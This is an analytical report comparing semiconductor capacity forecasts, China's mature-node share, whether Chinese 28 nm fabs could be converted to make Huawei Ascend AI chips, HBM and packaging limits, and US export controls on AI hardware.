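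SEMI expects 200 mm capacity to grow in 2026, while TrendForce expects it to decline. The forecasts may differ because SEMI includes fabs that companies run for their own power chips and sensors, while TrendForce's comments mainly concern foundries. If foundries had 30% of 200 mm capacity and cut it by 6%, as Sigmaintell expects, the rest of the industry would have to grow by about 7% for the total to rise by 3%. If foundries had 50%, the rest would have to grow by 12%, which seems a lot for one year. SEMI counts 16 new high-volume 200 mm fabs starting from 2026, so 7% growth is plausible, but SEMI may also be recording closures late.

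### Is 30% of capacity advanced, or 7%?

TrendForce's 7:3 ratio of mature to advanced capacity puts the advanced share at about 30%, while SEMI's figures for 2025 put it at only 6.5%. Most of the gap comes from what each source counts as total capacity. SEMI includes memory and companies' own fabs, whereas TrendForce News' *TrendForce Foresees China’s Mature Wafer Processes to Expand to 33% by 2027* (2023) describes the mature share as a share of the ten largest foundries' capacity.

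SEMI's January 2025 figures show how much the choice of total matters. All amounts are in millions of 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month:

| 7 nm and below, as a share of | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 2.2 ÷ 33.6 | 6.5% |
| All chips except DRAM and 3D NAND flash | 2.2 ÷ (33.6 − 4.5 − 3.7) | 8.7% |
| Foundries only | 2.2 ÷ 12.6 | 17.5% |

The last row assumes that foundries own all the capacity at 7 nm and below. Intel makes many of its own processors, but SEMI counts at least part of Intel as a foundry.

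The definition of "advanced" accounts for more of the gap. TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) counts 16/14 nm and below as advanced, which includes several nodes that SEMI leaves out. For advanced processes to reach 30% of foundry capacity, those nodes would have to provide another 1.6 million wpm, or about 700,000 in 300 mm wafers. That seems too high, since all the capacity at 7 nm and below comes to less than a million.

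Smaller foundries mostly run mature processes, so leaving them out raises the advanced share. If we assume the ten largest foundries have 85% of foundry capacity, the missing amount falls to about 450,000 wpm. TrendForce's ratio is also rounded. The two forecasts are therefore roughly compatible but can't be matched exactly. Neither gives the leading-edge share, which is smaller than SEMI's 6.5%.

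### How large is China's share?

Published figures for China's share range from about a quarter to nearly half, partly because they count different fabs. Liang and Li's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* covers only 28 nm foundries. Inside Retail Asia's *How will China's chip growth reshape global retail supply chains* (2026) reports a SEMI China forecast for 22 to 40 nm, and TelecomLead's *Chinese foundries to grow share in 12-inch wafer production capacity* gives TrendForce's estimate for 300 mm foundries at all nodes.

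Counting capacity by ownership also gives different totals from counting it by location. TSMC's fab in Nanjing, for example, is in China but isn't Chinese-owned. IDC (2023) classifies foundry production by location, and TechInsights' *Semi capacity in China to grow 40% in next 5 years* includes foreign-owned fabs. TrendForce's figure for the ten largest foundries counts by company. SEMI (2024) attributes its China total to "Chinese chipmakers" but appears to count by location, since it gives Southeast Asia 1.8 million wpm, and companies from outside the region own many of the large fabs there, such as UMC's in Singapore.

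| Forecast | What China has a share of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 2024 | mature capacity of the ten largest foundries | over 25% at end of 2025 |
| TelecomLead | 300 mm foundry capacity, all nodes | 26–28% in 2026 |
| IDC | foundry production, all nodes | 29% in 2027 |
| SEMI, 2024 | capacity for all chips and wafer sizes | 30% in 2025 |
| Liang and Li | 28 nm foundry capacity | 31% by 2027 |
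| TrendForce, 2023 | mature foundry capacity | 33% in 2027 |
| Inside Retail Asia | capacity at 22–40 nm | 37% in 2026, 42% in 2028 |
| SemiMedia | mature capacity | 47% in 2027 |

TrendForce's forecast of China's share of mature-node capacity in 2027 rose from 33% to 47% in a year. Its analyst had said in November 2023 that the 33% might increase, but the size of the change suggests that TrendForce also changed what it was counting. TrendForce's *Capacity and Price Competitions to Intensify in China in 2025* (2024) forecasts that mature capacity will grow by 6% in 2025, with about 70% of the increase coming from Chinese foundries. If both figures held every year from 2023, China's share would rise from 29% to about 38% by 2027. For it to reach 47% with the same growth in total capacity, Chinese capacity would have to double in four years while everyone else's fell by 6%. Either TrendForce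 expected much faster Chinese growth after 2025, or the 47% includes fabs that weren't counted in the 29%.

These forecasts also depend on export policy. TelecomLead's range of 26–28% reflects only whether governments would approve exports to China of equipment for 40 and 28 nm production. TrendForce expected 28% with approval and 26% without it.

### Checking SEMI's totals

SEMI's earlier forecasts of 300 mm capacity are close to the figures implied by its June 2025 forecast, which projects growth of 7% a year to 11.1 million wafers per month in 2028. Working back from 2028 at that rate gives 9.7 million for 2026 (11.1 ÷ 1.07²), compared with the 9.6 million that SEMI forecast in March 2023. The same calculation gives 9.1 million for 2025, compared with the 9.2 million forecast in SEMI (2022).

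This compares SEMI's forecasts with each other, so it isn't an independent test. If SEMI overestimates the capacity of a secretive company's fabs, the same mistake could appear in every edition. But by June 2025, companies had already built or were equipping most of the fabs that would run in 2026, so SEMI was estimating much less of the total than in 2023.

Long construction times make this kind of forecast easier. Of the 366 fabs and lines SEMI listed in March 2023, 258 were already operating. SEMI still had to predict growth, though. Its 2022 figures imply a capacity of about 6.9 million wafers per month that year, so a forecast of no growth would have been almost 30% too low for 2026.

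SEMI has since made only small changes to its totals. Its forecast of the whole industry's 2025 capacity went from 33.7 million wpm in June 2024 to 33.6 million in January 2025. Its estimate of China's 2024 capacity changed slightly more, from 8.6 million wpm in early 2024 to 8.85 million in June.

The 2026 investment boom has had little effect on the expected number of wafers. Growth of 8% a year from 9.7 million would give 11.3 million wafers per month in 2028, 2% above the June 2025 forecast. Yet Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that SEMI expects spending on 300 mm equipment to rise by 31% in 2026, to $149 billion. Besides the cost of newer processes, timing may help explain why expected capacity has risen so much less than spending. A new line usually takes more than a year to fill with tools, and SEMI expects 13 new 300 mm lines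 to start operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027, according to IT之家's *SEMI 预测：全球 300mm 晶圆厂设备投资 2029 年将达 2270 亿美元* (2026).

SEMI changes its spending forecasts faster. Between its June and third-quarter editions, it raised expected growth in memory equipment spending from 29% to 32% for 2026, and from 11% to 15% for 2027.

### What happened to the predicted glut?

TrendForce warned in October 2023 that China's expansion could flood the market and start a price war, especially in display drivers, image sensors and power transistors. In June 2024, SEMI mentioned the "potential risks of an overshoot" in China. By October 2024, TrendForce expected utilisation of only 75–80% in 2025, and customers were placing orders just one quarter ahead.

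This was about right for 2025. Foundries kept undercutting one another, and the largest foundries' 200 mm fabs ran at about 80%. TrendForce also saw little chance of a lasting surplus at 28 nm, the Taipei Times reported, because so many products use that node and demand outside China was growing. That judgement has held up, though AI turned out to matter more than either factor.

The market turned within months, and by March 2026 Zeng was describing a rebound in mature-node prices. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that the Chinese foundries that might have flooded the market ran at full capacity in the first half of the year, raised their prices and made money, mostly on orders from Chinese customers.

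Not every Chinese foundry did well. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) describes a Guangzhou foundry with persistent losses and negative gross margins, so its wafers cost more to make than they sell for. These losses are weak evidence of continued oversupply, because a new fab has to write off expensive tools before it reaches full volume, and some of the losses may date from the low prices of 2025.

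Forecasters' largest error was on demand. At TrendForce's November 2023 seminar, analyst Joanne Chiao said that AI chips used only 4% of wafers and so had a limited effect on the wider industry. She saw an opportunity for mature-node foundries in power-management chips, so TrendForce had the direction right but not the scale. A year later, TrendForce still expected the recovery to come mainly from phones, computers, cars and industrial equipment.

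If utilisation rose from 78% in 2025, near the middle of TrendForce's forecast, to 91% in late 2026, foundries were processing about 17% more wafers even without any growth in capacity, or 24% more if capacity grew by 6%. These figures are approximate because the 91% comes from a different researcher and covers a single quarter. Some of the extra orders may have come from customers building up stocks because they fear a shortage.

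Closures mattered more at 200 mm, where, by the earlier estimate, they explain about two-thirds of the rise in utilisation. World 200 mm capacity started to shrink in 2025, according to SemiMedia's *8-inch wafer foundry capacity tightens in 2026 as utilization rises* (2026). TrendForce's list of major projects for 2025, published only months earlier, contained expansions.

Fab conversions are the hardest change to see in a capacity total. When TSMC converts a 28 nm fab to 4 nm, or Micron buys a logic fab to make memory, foundry customers lose mature capacity, but SEMI's 300 mm count may barely change. TSMC's reported cut of 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm is a quarter of its previous wafer starts at that node, but only 0.5% of the world's 300 mm capacity. SEMI's total can therefore be accurate to within 2% and still not reveal a cut large enough to make chip designers look for another foundry.

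TrendForce now expects the shortage to continue. It predicts that the effects of TSMC's cuts will grow after the second half of 2027. But for 200 mm fabs, it forecasts only that utilisation will stay above 80% through the first half of 2027. Utilisation could therefore fall almost to its 2025 level without proving the forecast wrong.

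## Can China's mature-node fabs be converted to make AI chips?

Some of China's mature-node fabs could probably be converted to make AI chips. SMIC already makes AI chips for Huawei on 7 nm-class processes, using the same type of immersion DUV scanner that 28 nm fabs use. But a converted fab would produce far fewer wafers than before, and Huawei currently has a greater shortage of memory than of logic dies. China's mature-node capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips it could make.

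### What a 28 nm fab has and what it lacks

A 28 nm fab already has a cleanroom, power and water supplies, immersion scanners, and many of the machines a 7 nm fab needs for cleaning, coating and etching wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, describes ASML's NXT:1980 immersion scanner as "perfectly capable" of 7 nm-class logic. In September 2025, Chinese chipmakers could still buy the scanner, even for some SMIC sites.

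Chips made at 28 nm and 7 nm differ mainly in their transistors. At 28 nm the transistors are flat, while at 7 nm the silicon stands up in thin fins with the gate wrapped around three sides. To make fins, a fab needs etching tools that cut deep, narrow shapes very evenly, deposition tools that add films almost one layer of atoms at a time, and more inspection. It also needs more tools of most kinds, because a 7 nm wafer goes through many more steps. Export controls cover some of these tools. The fab's engineers also have to develop a working process, which can take years of trial production.

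Many mature fabs aren't candidates for conversion. A 200 mm fab can't use immersion scanners, which handle 300 mm wafers, and a 300 mm fab that stops at 65 nm can do most of its work with dry scanners. The remaining candidates are mainly 28 nm lines and perhaps some 40 nm lines.

Conversion also shrinks a fab's capacity, because each wafer needs more exposures. If a 28 nm fab makes 40,000 wafers per month with 10 immersion exposures per wafer, and a 7 nm-class wafer made without EUV needs 40 exposures, the same scanners can handle only 10,000 wafers per month. These exposure counts are assumptions, but any realistic counts would give a large drop.

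The owner would also lose its existing business, which is doing well. SMIC had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and was running close to full capacity, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Orders for power-management and controller chips for AI grew faster than SMIC had expected. Converting 28 nm lines could therefore worsen a shortage of other parts that AI servers need.

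### A new fab in an old building

TSMC's reported conversion of Fab 15A to 4 nm avoids most of these problems because it uses new tools. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Upgrades Central Taiwan 28/22nm Fab to 4nm* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the project will cost over NT$100 billion (roughly $3 billion), including cleanrooms and equipment. TSMC is moving some of the old tools to its plant in Dresden, Germany, which should start mass production in 2027, so some of the 28 nm capacity will reappear in Europe.

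How many 4 nm wafers the building can produce depends on its floor space and the new tools, and hardly at all on the old fab's 28 nm capacity. A Chinese company could empty a 28 nm fab in the same way, but it couldn't buy EUV scanners to put inside.

SMIC instead makes more advanced chips with older types of tools. Its newest process uses equipment it bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, according to 3DTested. This shows that immersion scanners can make advanced chips, but SMIC doesn't seem to have publicly described converting a working 28 nm line to 7 nm. Hua Hong may be closer to an example of conversion. TrendForce reports that the foundry, which previously focused on mature nodes, has joined the move into advanced production under pressure from central and local governments. However, it could be using new lines rather than converting old ones.

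Much of China's expansion in advanced chips uses new cleanrooms. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei and its network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, which made them the world's fourth-largest buyer.

### How multi-patterning works

The pitch of a row of wires is the width of one wire plus the gap beside it. For a regular row of lines, *k₁* in the resolution formula given earlier can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, so an immersion scanner can print lines no narrower than about 36 nm, with a pitch of 72 nm. SMIC's newest process, N+3, has a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nm, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Splitting the pattern in two would reach a pitch of 36 nm at best, so SMIC has to split it in four on the tightest layers.

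The most direct method is to divide the wires among several masks. The fab prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, lines up the next mask and repeats the process, so each set lands in the gaps left by the others.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning avoids some of that alignment:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines at four times the final pitch, which would be 130 nm for N+3.
2. A deposition tool covers the lines with a thin, even film.
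3. An etching tool removes the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where there was one line.
5. The fab etches this pattern into a layer below and repeats steps 2 to 4, which doubles the number of lines again.
6. The scanner prints additional masks that mark where to cut the lines, and the fab etches the finished pattern into the chip.

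Both methods take more work than a single EUV exposure. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* infers that quadruple exposure takes at least four times as much scanner time at that step. That is right if the fab uses four separate masks, but in the self-aligned method, one exposure defines all the lines and the others are for cuts. This may save scanner time but requires more deposition and etching tools.

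Alignment also gets harder. At a pitch of 32.5 nm, the wires and gaps are each about 16 nm wide. If one set of wires lands 4 nm too far to the side, the gap on one side shrinks to about 12 nm and the gap on the other side grows to about 20 nm. Such errors become more acute as multi-patterning gets more aggressive, according to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. In the self-aligned method, the thickness of the film sets the spacing, but each cut must still hit the right wire and miss its neighbours.

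The extra steps also take time. SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, Huawei's AI accelerator, while TSMC takes about three for similar nodes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Multi-patterning probably explains only part of this gap, since TSMC's original 7 nm process also used no EUV. A long cycle doesn't reduce monthly output once the line is full, but it slows improvement. If engineers have to wait for finished chips to see whether a change worked, SMIC can complete about one and a half rounds of changes a year, compared with about four at TSMC.

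Each step can also damage the wafer. If a process has 200 extra steps and each leaves 99.9% of the dies unharmed, 82% survive them all. 3DTested quotes TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, who expects N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because of its tight metal pitch.

### How advanced is N+3?

SMIC's N+3 is its third generation of 7 nm technology. Its minimum metal pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current 18A processors, even though 18A is a much newer process. Ahmad and Wagner call their own comparison cherry-picked, and Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, adds that N+3's transistor density is well below 18A's.

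N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which does use EUV. According to Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada*, SMIC achieved this by using quadruple patterning, removing fins that the circuits didn't need, placing electrical contacts directly above the transistor gates, and making its standard logic blocks 5% shorter than TSMC's.

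TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that SMIC's N+3 process is still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, or twice the density of N+3. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only 20% denser than N+3, and thinks SMIC will get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

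### How many wafers does Huawei need?

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm², made on N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because large ones yield badly at SMIC.

Neither company publishes its yields. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a 137 mm² Kirin phone chip that it assumes has a 70% yield. By the yield formula given earlier, this corresponds to 0.26 defects per square centimetre, four times the density assumed for Nvidia's B200. The table uses that figure and half of it:

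| Die | Dies per wafer | Defects per cm² | Yield | Wafers per million good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 76 | 0.26 | 18% | 74,000 |
| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 76 | 0.13 | 42% | 31,000 |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 137 | 0.26 | 35% | 21,000 |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 137 | 0.13 | 59% | 12,000 |

A million good dies are enough for 500,000 accelerators. At the higher defect density, making the die 40% smaller reduces the number of wafers needed by 72%.

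Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If SMIC made all the dies at the lower yields, and 80% of packages worked, these chips would take about 135,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at year-end to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. On that forecast, Ascends would need only about a fifth to a quarter of SMIC's capacity at these nodes in 2026.

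Patel and colleagues are even more optimistic, writing that 20,000 wafers per month would be enough to produce millions of Ascend dies a month. That can't be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.5 million dies of that size, even if every die works. Their broader argument, that SMIC could make a few million dies a year with a modest share of its capacity, is still sound.

Phones also use these processes. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. That is about 2.6 million a month. At 137 mm² per chip and a 70% yield, making those chips would take roughly 9,000 wafers per month. Ascends and Kirins together would then need about 20,000 wafers per month, less than half of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

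Yet advanced wafers don't seem plentiful in China. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, needs the same wafers and is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Actual yields may be lower than the table assumes, or SMIC may have less usable capacity than Patel and colleagues think. The eight-month cycle also limits supply in 2026, because chips finished that year come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when its capacity was smaller.

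### How many Ascends does Huawei make?

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of about five. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US export-control office, in his June 2025 testimony to Congress (UDN). The White House later relied on a much higher estimate for 2026, according to a Bloomberg report described by Tom's Hardware. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports Huawei's own plans, based on unnamed sources. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) reports estimates that Nvidia presented to the US government.

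| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using only Chinese HBM |
| Huawei's plans, via Gulf News | up to 1 million dies | 1.6 million dies |
| Nvidia, via The Wire China | 1 million | 910C output reaching 50,000 a month |
| US officials, late 2025 | | "a few million" 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Gulf News figures seem high because they count dies rather than accelerators. Huawei reportedly planned 600,000 two-die 910Cs for 2026 and 100,000 of a new four-die chip. That is 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 accelerators.

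Much of the disagreement about 2025 may be over who made the dies. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 910C has two dies and the older 910B has one, so the 2025 chips needed about 1.5 million. Even if every 2024 chip also had two, the two years together would have needed only about 2.5 million. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied nearly all of Huawei's output, and TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C. If Kessler meant only what China could make for itself, his figure of 200,000 may be compatible with total shipments of about 800,000.

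Neither Kessler's figure nor the later official one was published with a method, and both suited the policy of the time. Kessler's low figure suggested that export controls were working, though he also warned Congress against a false sense of security. The later estimate supported the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, disputed it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, arguing that China might not be able to make the 910C at scale without TSMC. Nvidia also stood to benefit from the higher numbers because it was asking for permission to export.

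Epoch AI's estimate is easier to check because it adds up the memory available for each type of chip. It also matches the 1.5 million units that Huawei expects to ship in 2026, according to another Wall Street Journal report. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's reported target of 750,000 units of one model, the 950PR, so the two figures aren't fully independent.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, acknowledged in the autumn of 2026 that the company's production capacity fell short of demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports a similar admission at the company's September conference. Because Huawei has reasons to exaggerate its progress, these admissions are fairly good evidence of a shortage, though they don't show which component is short.

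Chip counts also overstate Huawei's computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Using deliberately generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations similarly finds that even 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 would provide only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power.

### Memory is the tighter limit

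Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could have made many more than 805,000 Ascends in 2025 with enough HBM. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million HBM stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung, before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. A 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so those stacks were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages worked:

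*Huawei's stock = 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB*

*memory used = (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB*

The chips in the second line are the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls this part highly speculative.

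Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT starts 5,000 wafers per month for HBM at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT's DRAM capacity was already a little over 250,000 wafers per month in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, but the company needs additional tools to make the vertical connections in HBM. It can still buy advanced versions of these tools from Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI puts China's HBM about two generations behind the frontier.

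Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's newer estimate is similar, with CXMT and the smaller XMC supplying enough HBM for 240,000 units of the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM.

But Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei's total output would fall in 2026 unless it could smuggle more HBM. Epoch AI expects it to nearly double, mainly because of the 950PR. This chip probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. Huawei therefore avoided part of the HBM shortage by making a more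 specialised chip.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies would start processing 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

### Packaging and China's own scanners

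Packaging looks like less of a constraint. China has assembled chips for foreign companies for decades, and JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built up scale and experience. JCET has developed packaging that places dies side by side or stacks them, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are also adding capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies into HBM.

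China can import most of the machines it needs for this work. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover the main tools for bonding, aligning and cutting wafers, although they cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with copper. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Some of those machines may be for ordinary electronics, so the increase is only a rough sign of investment in AI packaging.

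Huawei hopes that stacking will eventually make up for SMIC's older processes. Its Kirin 9050 phone chip, already in mass production, spreads logic over two layers, and Huawei claims this increased transistor density by 53.5%. The first Ascend to use stacking isn't due until 2030. Large dies make stacking much harder. Unless Huawei can test the dies before bonding them, at the defect density used above, both dies in a two-layer stack would work 49% of the time if each is 137 mm², but only 12% of the time if each is 400 mm².

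Lithography is harder for China to replace than packaging. In November 2026, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment displayed a model of a new dry scanner. The company says, through state media, that several units have run on production lines at leading Chinese logic and memory makers and helped produce more than 10 million wafers. Even if this is accurate, a dry scanner can't print features as fine as an immersion machine can, because without water between the lens and the wafer, its numerical aperture can't exceed 1. It can print a chip's coarser layers, which would free more of a fab's ASML scanners for the fine ones.

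China still depends on ASML for most of its immersion capacity and has no EUV scanner in commercial production. Epoch AI thinks Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines probably won't succeed until after 2030. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst whom Global Times often quotes, is generally upbeat about China's progress, but he also names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

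### From mature wafers to accelerators

SMIC's total capacity was about 1.12 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, or nearly 500,000 in 300 mm wafers. If that total includes the 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, only about 12% of it can make AI logic. SMIC added about 44,000 wafers a month of 300 mm-equivalent capacity over the previous year, but the total doesn't show how much of that was at 7 nm.

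Suppose China converted 100,000 wpm of 28 nm capacity, and the wafer count fell by three-quarters, as in the earlier example. The remaining 25,000 wpm would produce about 14.5 million Ascend 950 dies a year at the lower yield in the table, enough for 7 million accelerators. At 96 GB each, the accelerators would need roughly 700 million GB of HBM, about 30 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese manufacturers in 2026. Almost all the extra dies would have to wait for memory or go into chips like the 950PR.

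Conversions could matter more later in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei could also pair each gigabyte of HBM with more logic, as Nvidia may do. Epoch AI notes that this could shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafers. If so, the number of 28 nm fabs with immersion scanners would become a more useful figure.

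## Can mature-node forecasts inform compute governance?

Mature-node forecasts can help a government judge its exposure to a cut-off of Chinese legacy chips. They give weak warning of shortages in parts such as power chips and are almost useless for estimating how many AI chips the world can make. Most export rules on AI hardware also apply to other parts of the supply chain.

### Where export rules apply

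US rules rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The table lists the main rules on sales to China as of December 2026. The limits for finished chips come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and the HBM rule comes from the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

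| Item | Government | What the rule covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | US | case-by-case review if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s; otherwise a presumption of denial | 15 January 2026 |
| Remote use of AI chips | US | data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies | 19 November 2026 |
| HBM | US | stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per mm² | 2 December 2024 |
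| Foundry and packaging services | US | logic chips at 16/14 nm and below | January 2025, tightened 19 November 2026 |
| EUV scanners | Netherlands, US | all models | Dutch licence withheld since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | US | resolution of 45 nm or less and overlay error of 2.4 nm or less | November 2023 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands | ASML's NXT:2000i and newer; later also the 1970i and 1980i | September 2023; September 2024 |
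| Immersion DUV scanners | Japan | part of a list of 23 types of chipmaking equipment | July 2023 |

The HBM threshold is low. An 11 by 11 mm HBM4 stack that moves 2 TB/s has a bandwidth density of about 17 GB/s per mm², more than eight times the threshold.

The 2023 Federal Register rule calculates the resolution limit for scanners using the formula given earlier, with *k₁* set to 0.25. This gives about 36 nm for an immersion scanner and about 52 nm for a dry one, so a 45 nm limit separates them. Overlay is how accurately the machine lines up one layer with the next. Chinese chipmakers could still buy the NXT:1980 in 2025 because the scanner rules mostly require licences, which governments can grant.

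The foundry rule makes chip factories and packaging companies presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless they show otherwise. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 version, one way to show this was for a trusted packager to confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Phone chips could pass that test, but a B300, which has 208 billion, could not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule narrows these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers in some friendly countries, including Israel, will face immediate disruption unless the US has already approved them.

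The November rule's larger change concerns data centres. Chinese companies could already rent abroad the chips they could not import, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to close this gap. The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre that starts serving a Chinese-owned customer may need a licence even for chips already installed. The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand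 and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies.

These rules depend on a chip's performance, its node, a machine's precision or a customer's ownership, not on how many wafers a country can process. Forecasters' categories only partly match the rules. TrendForce counts 16 nm and below as advanced, which is close to the foundry rule's threshold. SEMI counts only 7 nm and below, so its advanced category leaves out several nodes that the rule covers.

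### US measures on Chinese legacy chips

The United States uses separate measures for mature-node chips from China to reduce its dependence on Chinese suppliers and to respond to subsidies it considers unfair.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department began a survey of how US companies obtain mature-node chips. That December, it reported that about two-thirds of US products containing chips had some from China, and that about half of the companies didn't know where their chips came from. The US Trade Representative then opened an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. In December 2025, the office concluded that China's pursuit of dominance in these chips was unreasonable and burdened US commerce. It set the new tariff at zero until June 2027, when the tariff will rise to a rate the office will announce at least 30 days beforehand.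 A 50% tariff from an earlier Section 301 case has applied to Chinese semiconductors since January 2025.

These tariffs apply to chips imported separately, but many Chinese legacy chips arrive inside finished products. They also have little effect on AI computing. If a server contained $20 of Chinese controllers, a 50% tariff would add at most $10 to the cost of a machine that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

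### Estimating AI chip output

Predicting AI chip output requires data on the supply of leading-edge wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging, and on how much of each an accelerator uses. Mature-node forecasts include none of this. CNAS estimates that AI computing production is growing more than threefold a year, while TrendForce expected mature-node capacity to grow by 6% in 2025.

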